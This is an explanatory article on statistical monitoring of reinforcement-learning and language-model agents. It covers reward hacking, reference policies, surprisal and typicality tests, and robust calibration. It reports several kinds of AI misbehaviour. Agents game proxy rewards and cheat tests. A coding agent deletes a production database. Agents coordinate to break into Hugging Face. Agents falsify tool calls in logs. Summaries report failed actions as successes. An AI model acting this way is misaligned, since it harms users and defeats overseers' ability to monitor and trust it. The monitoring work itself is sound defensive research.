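# Statistical Detection of Anomalous Action Sequences in Reinforcement-Learning Agents

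## What an anomalous action sequence is, and what a detector reports

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game players and, more recently, language models that carry out tasks on a computer. The agent learns whatever behaviour raised the reward in training, and sometimes its designers neither intended nor expected that behaviour. Statistical detection of anomalous action sequences is one way to notice when this happens. Engineers record the agent's actions, compare them with a statistical description of normal behaviour, and investigate the sequences that fit it poorly.

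*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation in a region of low probability under the distribution of normal behaviour. An observation $x$ is anomalous if $p^+(x) \le c$, where $p^+$ is the probability density of normal observations and $c$ is a small threshold. To apply this definition to an agent, somebody has to decide what counts as an observation $x$ and whose behaviour $p^+$ describes.

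### The car on the on-ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as possible and slow down when the car in front is too close. In the main illustration, a neural network drives one car, which starts on the ramp and has to merge.

At each step the network receives the position and velocity of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. These values are the state, or strictly the part of it that the agent can observe. The network then sets the car's acceleration, which is the action. The network is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run of the simulation is an episode, and the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

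The designers want a short average commute, the true reward, but they trained the networks on a similar-looking proxy reward, the average velocity of all the cars. With small networks, the two rewards roughly agreed. The car merged, and the highway traffic slowed slightly to let it in. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. Average velocity rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

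Suppose nineteen cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all twenty then travel at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays at 0 while the other nineteen travel at 20, the average is 19, so standing still earns a higher reward.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the true reward. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to cover language models that satisfy a test without doing the task, whether or not they are being trained. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes reward hacking in deployment as a gap between stated and intended requirements, where the easiest plan that fits the user's words is one the user would have refused.

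The stopped car is anomalous because it is next to an open gap. Zero velocity alone is common, since cars stand still in every traffic jam. Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly. They also describe group anomalies, in which every member of a series may look ordinary while the series as a whole does not. Waiting on a ramp for a whole episode is abnormal even though waiting there for a second is normal, which is why it helps to examine sequences as well as single actions.

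### Faults, changed policies and exploited rewards

A sensor fault could have produced the same trajectory. If the car's distance sensor had jammed at zero metres, a good policy would also have stopped on the ramp.

Much of the research on anomalies in reinforcement learning concerns faults like this. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, separate sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes (such as a smudge on a robot's camera lens), from semantic ones, which change how the environment responds to actions (such as a change in gravity). Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, produce test cases by running a normal policy in a normal environment until a random moment, then keeping the policy but switching to a faulty environment in which, for example, a sensor reads zero,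 is off by a constant factor, or drifts.

A second cause is a change in the policy, for example when somebody loads the wrong network, trains the agent further, or trains it on something else. *OIL-AD* (2024), a framework for finding anomalies in recorded decisions, covers both policy changes and the faults. It attributes anomalous behaviour either to an anomalous intention, meaning a different reward function, or to unexpected transitions in the environment.

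In reward hacking, the policy is the one that training produced, and it is collecting the reward it was trained to collect. Nothing has broken or been swapped.

An engineer who has kept a copy of the original policy can narrow down the cause of an anomaly by feeding the copy the recorded states. If the copy gives low probability to the recorded actions, the running policy has changed. If the copy would have acted the same way, the cause is in the sensors, the environment or the reward. But a copy of a reward-hacking policy reproduces the hack, so catching hacking requires a different policy for comparison. For the same reason, results on detecting faults do not automatically carry over to reward hacking. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) perturbs observations, timing and dynamics around one trained policy. Good performance on it shows that a detector can pick up a broken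 sensor, but is little evidence that it can detect a policy that exploits its reward while every sensor works.

### Unusual and wrong are different properties

A similar argument arose earlier in computer security. Intrusion detection grew from a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who expected attacks to show up as abnormal use of a system. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, objected that researchers had applied this premise to networks without checking it, and had also assumed the converse, that abnormal activity is malicious. They saw many exceptions to both assumptions. They also pointed out that what counts as malicious depends on local policy. For example, file sharing that a military site forbids may be normal at a university. Similarly, whether an agent's actions are wrong depends on the true reward, which can't be learned from any amount of data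 about usual behavior.

Stopping on the ramp is both wrong and unusual (compared with what the smaller networks do), while merging is neither. Problems arise when behavior is unusual but not wrong, or wrong but not unusual.

An action sequence can look strange because it is a harmless improvement. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, built the traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues later used, and tested it with 22 cars on a single-lane ring, where human-style driving produces waves of stopping and starting. When they gave one car a learned controller, it left much larger gaps ahead of it than either of the two hand-designed controllers they tried, and the waves disappeared. On a 260-metre ring, traffic settled near 4.82 metres per second, against 4.15 with one of the hand-designed controllers. A detector that measured distance from the hand-designed controllers would have flagged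 the learned one, even though traffic flowed better with it. Wu and colleagues add that smaller gaps would discourage other cars from cutting in on a road with several lanes, so the larger gaps may not be better there. A more famous example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol at Go. Google DeepMind, on its page *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of anyone using that move at 1 in 10,000 and credits it with helping to win the game.

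An agent can also do the wrong thing while behaving as it did in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally went past it and carried on to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Only the coin's position was new, so a detector that scored actions without states would have had no anomaly to find.

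Whether an action looks unusual depends on how finely the log describes it. In April 2026, according to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of the software company PocketOS said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. That call would look routine if the log recorded only that the agent had called a cloud provider, but it should look unusual if the log also recorded that the call deleted a production database. Belenky and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained a detector on commands and terminal output alone. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing, reading and searching files, so they looked like honest work.

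### What there is to judge, and what the record holds

A detector can assess a single step, an episode, a whole policy or a population of agents. Mittag and colleagues score every step. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge entire episodes, across 3,632 runs in which command-line agents cheated on a task and 2,352 in which they solved it legitimately. In Pan and colleagues' Polynomaly benchmark, the detector must judge a trained policy as a whole. If a thousand copies of one driving policy were on the road, an engineer could also track the share of cars waiting on ramps at any moment. A single waiting car would be weak evidence of a problem, but a tenfold rise in the share would be worth investigating.

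Longer records help because policies are usually somewhat random. A normal policy occasionally takes an improbable action, so one such action isn't enough to tell whether it came from the normal policy or from a different policy that takes it often. However, a normal policy seldom takes many improbable actions in a single episode.

Any error rate also needs a stated unit. Gates and Taylor cite an intrusion detector with false-alarm rates of 4% and 14%, and remark that the results are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the percentages refer to packets or whole sessions.

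A detector is limited by what the record contains. Actions alone give it the least information. If the record also includes states, the detector can check whether an action fits its situation. *OIL-AD* uses only sequences of states and actions from normal agents, with no access to rewards. Action probabilities carry more information than the single action the agent took, but getting them requires access to the policy network. With rewards, a detector can compare what the agent earned with what it achieved. Language-model agents often leave written reasoning as well, which can be the most informative part of the log, though an adversary could delete or alter it.

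### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The anomaly score is a number for each step, episode or policy, higher for cases less like the reference, and the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. To measure how well this works, researchers run the detector on cases whose status they already know. Here are invented counts for 1,100 episodes:

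| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous episodes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal episodes | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of anomalous cases that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that do, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. So this detector has a true-positive rate of 80% at 5% false positives, a phrase that recurs in the literature, often shortened to TPR@5%FPR. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them where they were. (Even in this table 50 of the 130 alarms are false, and the proportion gets worse when misbehaviour is rarer.)

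AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector's scores without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose two anomalous episodes score 9 and 4, and three normal ones score 5, 2 and 1. There are six pairs of one anomalous and one normal episode. The 9 is higher than all three normal scores and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

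A detector can have a high AUROC and a badly placed threshold, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Quan and colleagues asked six language models to rate transcripts for reward hacking and used a threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast both reached an AUROC of 0.960, but Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean responses and Grok 9.4%, though Grok's figure leaves out one of the six datasets. GPT-5 Nano had a lower AUROC, 0.817, and flagged 35.3% of the clean responses, largely because its scores were high overall. A higher threshold would have reduced those false alarms but caused the model to miss some hacks.

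AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. Belenky and colleagues compared a small neural network with a language-model judge on a cleaned set of command-line episodes. The judge had a slightly higher AUROC (0.951 versus 0.947), but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 71% of the hacks, while the network caught 83%.

The choice of measure also changes how much the written reasoning seems to matter. Bercovich and colleagues report that AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.92 when the judge doesn't see the reasoning, but the fuller figures that Belenky and colleagues reproduce show the true-positive rate at 5% false positives falling from 82% to 44%. Part of that drop occurs because the transcripts behind the 82% still contained the instruction to cheat. With that instruction removed from both versions, taking away the reasoning lowers the true-positive rate from 62% to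 44%, and AUROC only from 0.947 to 0.917.

The score can be based on three kinds of evidence. The first is the likelihood of the recorded actions under a reference policy, which is a policy that somebody has accepted as normal. This likelihood is low when the reference policy would seldom have taken those actions. For example, a network that merges would seldom stop beside an opening in traffic. The second is novelty, which is high when the states, actions or transitions are unlike anything in the records of normal runs. The third is the gap between the proxy reward and held-out measures, which are measures of success that nobody used to train or select the agent. This gap widens when the reward rises but performance on the task doesn't improve, as happened with average speed and commute time on the ramp. Only this gap bears directly on whether the behaviour is wrong, since likelihood and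 novelty measure how unusual it is.

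## Choosing and recording the reference behaviour

Likelihood and novelty scores measure distance from a reference, so the same episode can look normal against one reference and anomalous against another. As the reference, engineers can use a smaller policy that people have checked, an earlier checkpoint of the agent (a copy saved partway through training), human demonstrations, the agent's past behaviour, or other agents doing the same work.

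### Trusted policies, checkpoints and demonstrations

Pan and colleagues gave their detectors a trusted policy, "verified by humans to have acceptable (but not maximal) reward". They used small and medium-sized networks because these had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. For the on-ramp task, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. Unlike a set of recordings, a policy gives action probabilities in any state. The detector runs the untrusted policy and compares the two policies' probabilities in the states it reaches. These comparisons are least reliable in states that the trusted policy would never have reached.

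Checking a policy requires some measure of the true reward. Pan and colleagues could compute it in their simulators, and one of them used the results to label the tested policies as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. They then excluded the ambiguous ones. On a real road, people would have to judge the driving from recordings, and the ambiguous cases would remain in the evaluation.

The main drawback of a small trusted policy is that it is weak, so a better policy looks anomalous. Pan and colleagues also trained agents on Riverraid, a video game in which a plane flies up a river. They rewarded the agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Larger networks typically steered more skilfully, shot less and survived longer, which also raised their scores. Pan and colleagues didn't run their detectors on this game, but comparing these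 networks with a small one would probably have flagged the larger ones as anomalous.

An earlier checkpoint is usually closer to the current agent in skill, so fewer of the differences between them are harmless improvements. It is hard to choose how far back to go, however. In another version of Riverraid, where the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. A checkpoint from before the true reward began to fall would make a good reference, but a later one may already contain the hack. Finding that point requires the true reward or a held-out measure that follows it closely.

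Demonstrations are the most direct evidence of what people want, but they cover only the states the demonstrators reached. Competent drivers merge within seconds, so their recordings contain no examples of what to do after a minute on the ramp. A model fitted to the recordings will still assign probabilities to actions in that situation, but they are extrapolations.

A set of demonstrations can lack the failures a study needs. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied what phone-operating agents do after a tap fails, using AndroidControl, a collection of demonstrated phone tasks. They assumed that each demonstration's last action had completed its task, and they had to construct failures by pairing the record of the last tap with the screen from before it. Comparing actions with human play can also make good ones look strange, as happened with AlphaGo's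 Move 37 in Go.

### The agent's own past, and its peers

Once training is over, an agent's earlier episodes can serve as the reference, since they are easy to collect and come from the same policy doing the same work. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, used up to 10,000 recorded episodes of a fixed agent this way. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, they found that 300 were enough for reasonable results. They then changed gravity, the robot's mass or the penalty for movement, and tested whether the rewards had fallen. Comparing new episodes with this kind of reference can show that something has changed, but it can't reveal a hack that was already there when the recording began.

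Comparing agents with their peers requires no old recordings and accounts for changes that affect every agent, such as heavy traffic. It fails when the peers share the fault. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository and organised a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

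The 700 agents that joined were 58% of the board's users, so a detector that took the majority of users as its reference would have counted joining as normal. This is an inference from the numbers, as METR did not test such a detector. The result depends on which agents count as peers. The 700 were at most 3.5% of all the agents that OpenAI launched, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000, so joining would have looked rare in that group. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined, according to Redwood Research's (2026) edition of the same report.

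The similarity between agents was part of the problem here. About 95% of the attackers ran the same research model, many had impossible tasks, and they were recruiting one another. An engineer might well have picked one of the narrower groups, since comparing agents in similar situations seems sensible, but peers that run a different model, or that really can't communicate, should be less likely to go wrong together.

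A recent checkpoint might not have helped either. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so a checkpoint saved in June could already have behaved this way.

No candidate is safe to use alone, but their weaknesses differ. A small trusted policy is less likely to share a hack that the current agent and its peers all use. Comparison with the agent's own past behaviour is less likely to flag an improvement the agent made long ago. If an episode looks anomalous against one reference but not another, it is worth having a person read it.

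### What to log

For every step, the log should hold the state, the action the policy commanded, the action the system executed, the probabilities the policy gave to its actions, the task, the model version and the timestep.

Commanded and executed actions differ more often than one might expect. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that learned which articles to show on the news site MSN. Editors sometimes locked an article in place, which could override the system's choice, and typical systems record only the override. If a driving policy accelerates towards the car in front and an emergency brake overrides it, a log of executed actions would show what looks like careful driving. A log of commands alone would miss a mechanical fault such as a jammed accelerator.

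Agarwal and colleagues record the decision when the policy makes it and attach the reward when it arrives, because other processes can change the input data in between. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which describes the same Microsoft system, lists incorrectly recorded action probabilities among the common logging errors. An engineer can recompute the correct probabilities later, but only with the exact state and model version.

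The record includes the timestep because normal behaviour changes within an episode. Greenberg and Mannor found that the variance of HalfCheetah's rewards never stabilised during its 1,000 steps. A matched-time comparison removes this confounder by comparing an anomalous run's score with a clean run's score at the same timestep.

Records of language-model agents need one more field, the observed result of each action. These records often come from model-written summaries, which can describe what the agent was trying to do rather than what happened. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave a language model the screens from before and after 200 phone actions that had no effect, and it reported success for 78 of them (39%). A detector fitted to such summaries would be trained on records in which some failed steps look like completed ones.

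The log should also be somewhere the agent can't write. Redwood Research reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. Ordinary gaps were more common. Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because its container had reset, and none had timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps.

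### Splitting the data by task

The engineer divides the reference episodes into three parts: one to fit the model of normal behaviour, one to set the alarm threshold (calibration) and one to measure the error rates. A fitted model usually matches the episodes it learned from better than new ones. If the engineer also uses those episodes to set the threshold, it comes out too low and new normal episodes trigger too many alarms. If the engineer adjusts the threshold until the error rates on the third part look good, those rates no longer reliably predict performance on new episodes.

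If the agent will meet new tasks, splitting the episodes by task is better than splitting them at random. Suppose there are 500 normal episodes, ten from each of 50 tasks. After a random split, nearly every test episode shares a task with episodes in the fitting data, so the measured false-positive rate applies only to familiar tasks. Assigning 30 whole tasks to fitting, 10 to calibration and 10 to testing gives a better estimate of the rate on new tasks. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to tell whether the last step worked, hold out entire apps, tasks or shopping goals. They also keep all variants of one decision on the same side of the split.

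If the agent only does one task, the data can be split by episode, but never by step. Greenberg and Mannor found correlations between rewards hundreds of steps apart in HalfCheetah, so randomly splitting the steps would put nearly the same data on both sides.

### Bad episodes in the reference

Few teams can read every reference episode, so some bad ones are likely to get in. Suppose the detector measures only how long each car waits on the ramp, and raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the mean. In clean data the mean is 4 seconds and the standard deviation is 1 second, so the limit is 7 seconds. If 2 of 100 reference episodes contain a car that waits for 60 seconds, the mean rises to 5.1 seconds and the standard deviation to 7.9, which moves the limit to about 29 seconds. With 10 such episodes the limit is just over 60 seconds, so a 60-second wait no longer raises an alarm.

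Statisticians call this masking. With several measurements per episode, the usual score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference data and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Outliers shift $\mu$ and inflate $\Sigma$, so every distance shrinks, including their own.

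The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) limits the influence of bad episodes. From $n$ observations, it looks for the tightest group of $h$, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It computes the mean and covariance from these alone, then scales the covariance up to make up for the missing tails. In the ramp example with 10 bad episodes, the tightest 75 would all be normal, and the limit would return to roughly 7 seconds. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, apply the method to 59 wines with 13 measurements each. It clearly identifies seven outliers, none of which the ordinary distance flags.

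Setting $h$ to about half of the data protects against contamination of up to nearly half, but makes the estimates less efficient. With two measurements, Hubert and colleagues put the efficiency of the basic variance estimates at 6% of the ordinary method's, compared with 26% when $h$ is three quarters of the data. A reweighting step recovers much of the loss. They also recommend having more than five times as many observations as measurements.

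Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both the ordinary and the robust estimates on agents playing six Atari games. They summarised each game state with 50 numbers taken from inside the policy network, fitted a separate mean and covariance for each action, and scored a new state by its distance from the nearest fit. Half of the test states were abnormal, so 50% accuracy is chance. For the racing game Enduro, with images altered very slightly to mislead the policy, contaminating 10% of the reference data cut the ordinary method's accuracy from 99.4% to 66.2%. The robust method scored 96.1% with clean data and 97.7% with contaminated data.

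The robust version did not always resist contamination. In Breakout, with moderate random noise as the anomaly, it fell from 88.7% to 49.0% at the same level of contamination. This may be because contaminating 10% of all states can contaminate most of the states for an action the agent rarely takes, which is more than any choice of $h$ can withstand. The robust version was also well ahead in many tests with clean data, so resistance to contamination explains only part of its advantage. The contamination consisted of single abnormal states, whereas a hack that fills whole episodes with similar behaviour may form its own tight cluster, which would be harder to exclude.

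Contamination also affects calibration. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) sets thresholds from reference sets containing 5% outliers, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. Across six image datasets, the actual rate was 0.4%, but thresholds set from clean data would have caught about twice as many outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the reference cases also removed unusual but normal ones, which raised the false-positive rate to 3.6%. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed outliers gave a false-positive rate of 0.8% and detected 1.8 times as many outliers as the uncleaned reference set.

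For an agent, that would mean having people read the 50 reference episodes with the highest anomaly scores and delete only those that are actually wrong. This works only if bad episodes score high. If most reference episodes contain the same hack, the episodes without it will score high instead, so it makes sense to read some randomly chosen episodes as well.

### When to refresh the reference

A legitimate update, such as a new model version or a new tool, makes the old reference out of date. One response is to update the reference automatically as the agent changes. Zhang and colleagues do this during training by re-estimating their detector from a moving window of states it has accepted. This suits a policy that changes constantly, but every anomaly the detector misses becomes part of the next reference, and slow drift can go entirely undetected because the reference shifts with it.

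A safer rule is to freeze the reference for each model version and replace it only after a deliberate, identifiable change. Before the reference is replaced, the new version should be tested on held-out tasks. Its results should be at least as good as the previous version's, and people should read the episodes that score highest against the old reference. If the new version passes, the engineer collects new episodes, refits the reference model and resets the threshold, because the old threshold was set for the old model's scores.

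The new episodes should come from the agent's real work. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built a detector that vetoes a decision when the previous step seems to have failed, and found that calibration on constructed examples did not transfer reliably to live agents. The old reference is worth keeping, because scores against it show how much the agent's behaviour has changed over several updates. A rise in alarms with no known cause should be fully investigated before the reference is changed.

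## Scoring actions by their likelihood under a reference policy

The simplest likelihood score rises as the probability of the logged actions under the reference policy falls.

### Why the environment drops out

Suppose an episode starts in state $s_0$. At each step $t$ the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. The probability of the whole trajectory $\tau$ is

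$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the starting state, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks the action, and $P$ is the probability of the environment's observed response. On the highway ramp, $\rho$ covers the cars' starting positions, $\pi$ the network's choice of acceleration, and $P$ what the other drivers do next.

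Outside a simulator, nobody knows $\rho$ or $P$ exactly. Comparing two policies doesn't require them, however. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ act in the same environment, $\rho$ and $P$ appear in both probabilities and cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_{\pi_1}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

So the engineer only needs the action probabilities, which the policy networks can supply for every logged state.

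### Surprisal, with a three-action example

The surprisal of an action $a$ in state $s$ is $-\log \pi_0(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The surprisal of an episode's actions is the sum of the surprisals at each step, because the logarithm turns products into sums. When the reference policy is acting, the average surprisal is the policy's entropy, $H$, which measures how random the policy is.

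Suppose the reference policy picks action A, B or C with probability 0.90, 0.09 or 0.01, whatever the state. The three surprisals are 0.105, 2.408 and 4.605 nats. Weighting them by their probabilities gives an entropy of 0.358 nats per step, and the standard deviation is 0.785. Over $n$ steps the expected total is $nH$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the standardised score for an episode with total surprisal $S$ is

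$$z = \frac{S - nH}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 100 steps, the expected total is 35.8 nats and the standard deviation is 7.85. Here are four agents:

| Agent | A | B | C | Total surprisal | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 90 | 9 | 1 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Takes C more often | 86 | 9 | 5 | 53.8 | 2.3 |
| Always takes A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | −3.2 |
| Takes C exactly when it does harm | 90 | 9 | 1 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

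The agent that takes C five times is the easy case, but even here the normal curve underestimates how often reference episodes reach a high $z$. Under a normal curve, 1.1% of reference episodes would score 2.3 or more. The exact figure is about 2.1%, because a few extra Cs are enough to produce a very high total, which gives the distribution a long right tail. A threshold based on the normal curve would therefore cause about twice as many false alarms as intended.

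In a real task the probabilities vary with the state. A driver at a junction is less predictable than one on an empty road, so the detector should subtract the entropy of the state the agent was actually in:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t \left[-\log\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t) - H(s_t)\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma^2(s_t)}}.$$

This works even though each state depends on the one before. When the reference policy is acting, each bracketed term has mean zero whatever happened earlier, so the variance of the sum is still the sum of the terms' variances.

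The formula assumes that $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the normal behaviour. A model fitted to recordings of human drivers only approximates that policy, and its errors accumulate faster than the random variation does. In the three-action example, a consistent error of 0.05 nats per step moves $z$ by 0.6 over 100 steps, but by 6.4 over 10,000. If the reference policy always takes the same action in a given state, any other action has infinite surprisal. Giving every action a small minimum probability avoids this, but that minimum then determines how much one odd action can add to the score.

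### Behaviour that is too predictable

The agent that always takes A never takes an action that is improbable under the reference policy. A one-sided detector, which raises an alarm only for high surprisal, would therefore give it the most normal score possible. But if B is a safety check that the reference policy makes on 9% of steps, this agent has stopped checking. Only a two-sided detector, which also raises an alarm for unusually low surprisal, would flag it.

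The most probable sequence, 100 As in a row, is still abnormal. The reference policy produces it about once in 38,000 episodes. It is roughly 90 billion times as probable as any particular arrangement of 90 As, nine Bs and one C, but there are about 170 trillion such arrangements, and together they account for 5% of the reference policy's episodes.

Information theorists call the sequences that a source normally produces its typical set. These are the sequences whose average surprisal lies within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

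$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log p(x_t) - H\right| \le \epsilon.$$

For long enough sequences, nearly all of the probability falls inside this set, even though the single most probable sequence may lie outside it.

The experimental evidence comes mostly from image models, where this problem has also occurred. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to their own training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned the definition above into a two-sided test on batches of images. For one such model, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1% of normal batches.

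A two-sided test is somewhat less powerful than a one-sided test against anomalies with unusually low likelihood. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on single images, again with a model trained on animals and vehicles. Switching from the one-sided to the two-sided test raised AUROC from 0.16 to 0.69 for house numbers but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.77 for celebrity faces. An engineer who doesn't know whether the next anomaly will have unusually high or low likelihood should probably still use the two-sided test.

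Typicality tests also miss some anomalies, however much data is available. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their test detects any alternative distribution unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the reference's. In one of their experiments, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as it gave to clothing. Even with batches of 25 pictures, the test flagged 1% of the letter batches and 5% of the clothing batches.

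The order of actions can be lost in the same way. An agent that makes all nine of its safety checks at the start of the episode and none afterwards still has a $z$ of 0. Wang and colleagues address this with an autocorrelation test, which subtracts the model's prediction at each position and checks whether the remainders are correlated with those a fixed distance away. The test catches a sequence they constructed by repeating two values, chosen so that a typicality test always passes it.

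### When there is a model of the bad behaviour

The reference policy gives C a probability of 0.01 in every state, so C's surprisal is the same whenever the agent takes it. The agent that takes C exactly when C causes harm has the same action counts as the reference policy, and so the same surprisal.

If the engineers can write down or train a policy $\pi_1$ that misbehaves in the way they fear, they can use the log-likelihood ratio from the start of this section as the score. Suppose C is harmful in one state out of every 100, and $\pi_1$ always takes C there and never elsewhere. In the other states, it chooses between A and B in the same proportions as the reference. The harmful step is 100 times as probable under $\pi_1$ as under the reference, and the 99 steps without a C multiply the ratio by a further 2.7. The episode is therefore about 270 times as probable under $\pi_1$, although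 its surprisal was exactly average.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that when both distributions are known, no test has a higher true-positive rate than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate. That guarantee covers only the bad behaviour that somebody has modelled. Suppose $\pi_1$ picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05. The episode with five Cs is 63 times as probable under $\pi_1$ as under the reference, so the ratio detects it. But the episode of 100 As is 94 times as probable under the reference as under $\pi_1$, so the same detector would classify the agent that has stopped making safety checks as normal. It makes sense to run a likelihood-ratio test for each known kind of misbehaviour and a two-sided surprisal test for the rest.

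### Continuous actions and the choice of units

A car's acceleration can take any value in a range, so a policy gives it a probability density instead of a probability. A density is probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. If the reference policy picks accelerations evenly between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, the density is 0.5. In centimetres per second squared it is 0.005, which adds 4.6 nats to the surprisal of every action. This shift is harmless if all the scores use the same units, because it raises them equally.

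A nonlinear change of units can alter which actions look anomalous. Suppose the reference policy presses the brake pedal to a position spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the braking force is the square of that position. A light press of 0.1 and a hard press of 0.9 have the same density when the action is measured by pedal position, but the light press has nine times the density of the hard one when it is measured by force. A detector that uses force would therefore score hard braking as more anomalous than light braking, even though the driving is identical.

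Le Lan and Dinh (2021) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, data can be re-expressed continuously and reversibly so that the densities follow almost any chosen ranking of the data points. In two or more dimensions, such a change can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results assume a perfect density model, so better training would not help. They also apply to typicality tests.

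One remedy is to use the ratio of the densities under $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, because a change of units multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Another is to divide the actions into bins, such as gentle, moderate and hard braking, and use the probability of each bin. This makes the choice of bins explicit instead of leaving it to whoever designed the log format. Discrete actions involve a similar choice, because somebody has to decide which actions count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of splitting text into tokens, where different schemes lead to different probabilities.

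### Distances between policies

With access to both policy networks, a detector can compare their full action distributions in each state instead of scoring only the actions that the agent happened to take. The most common measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

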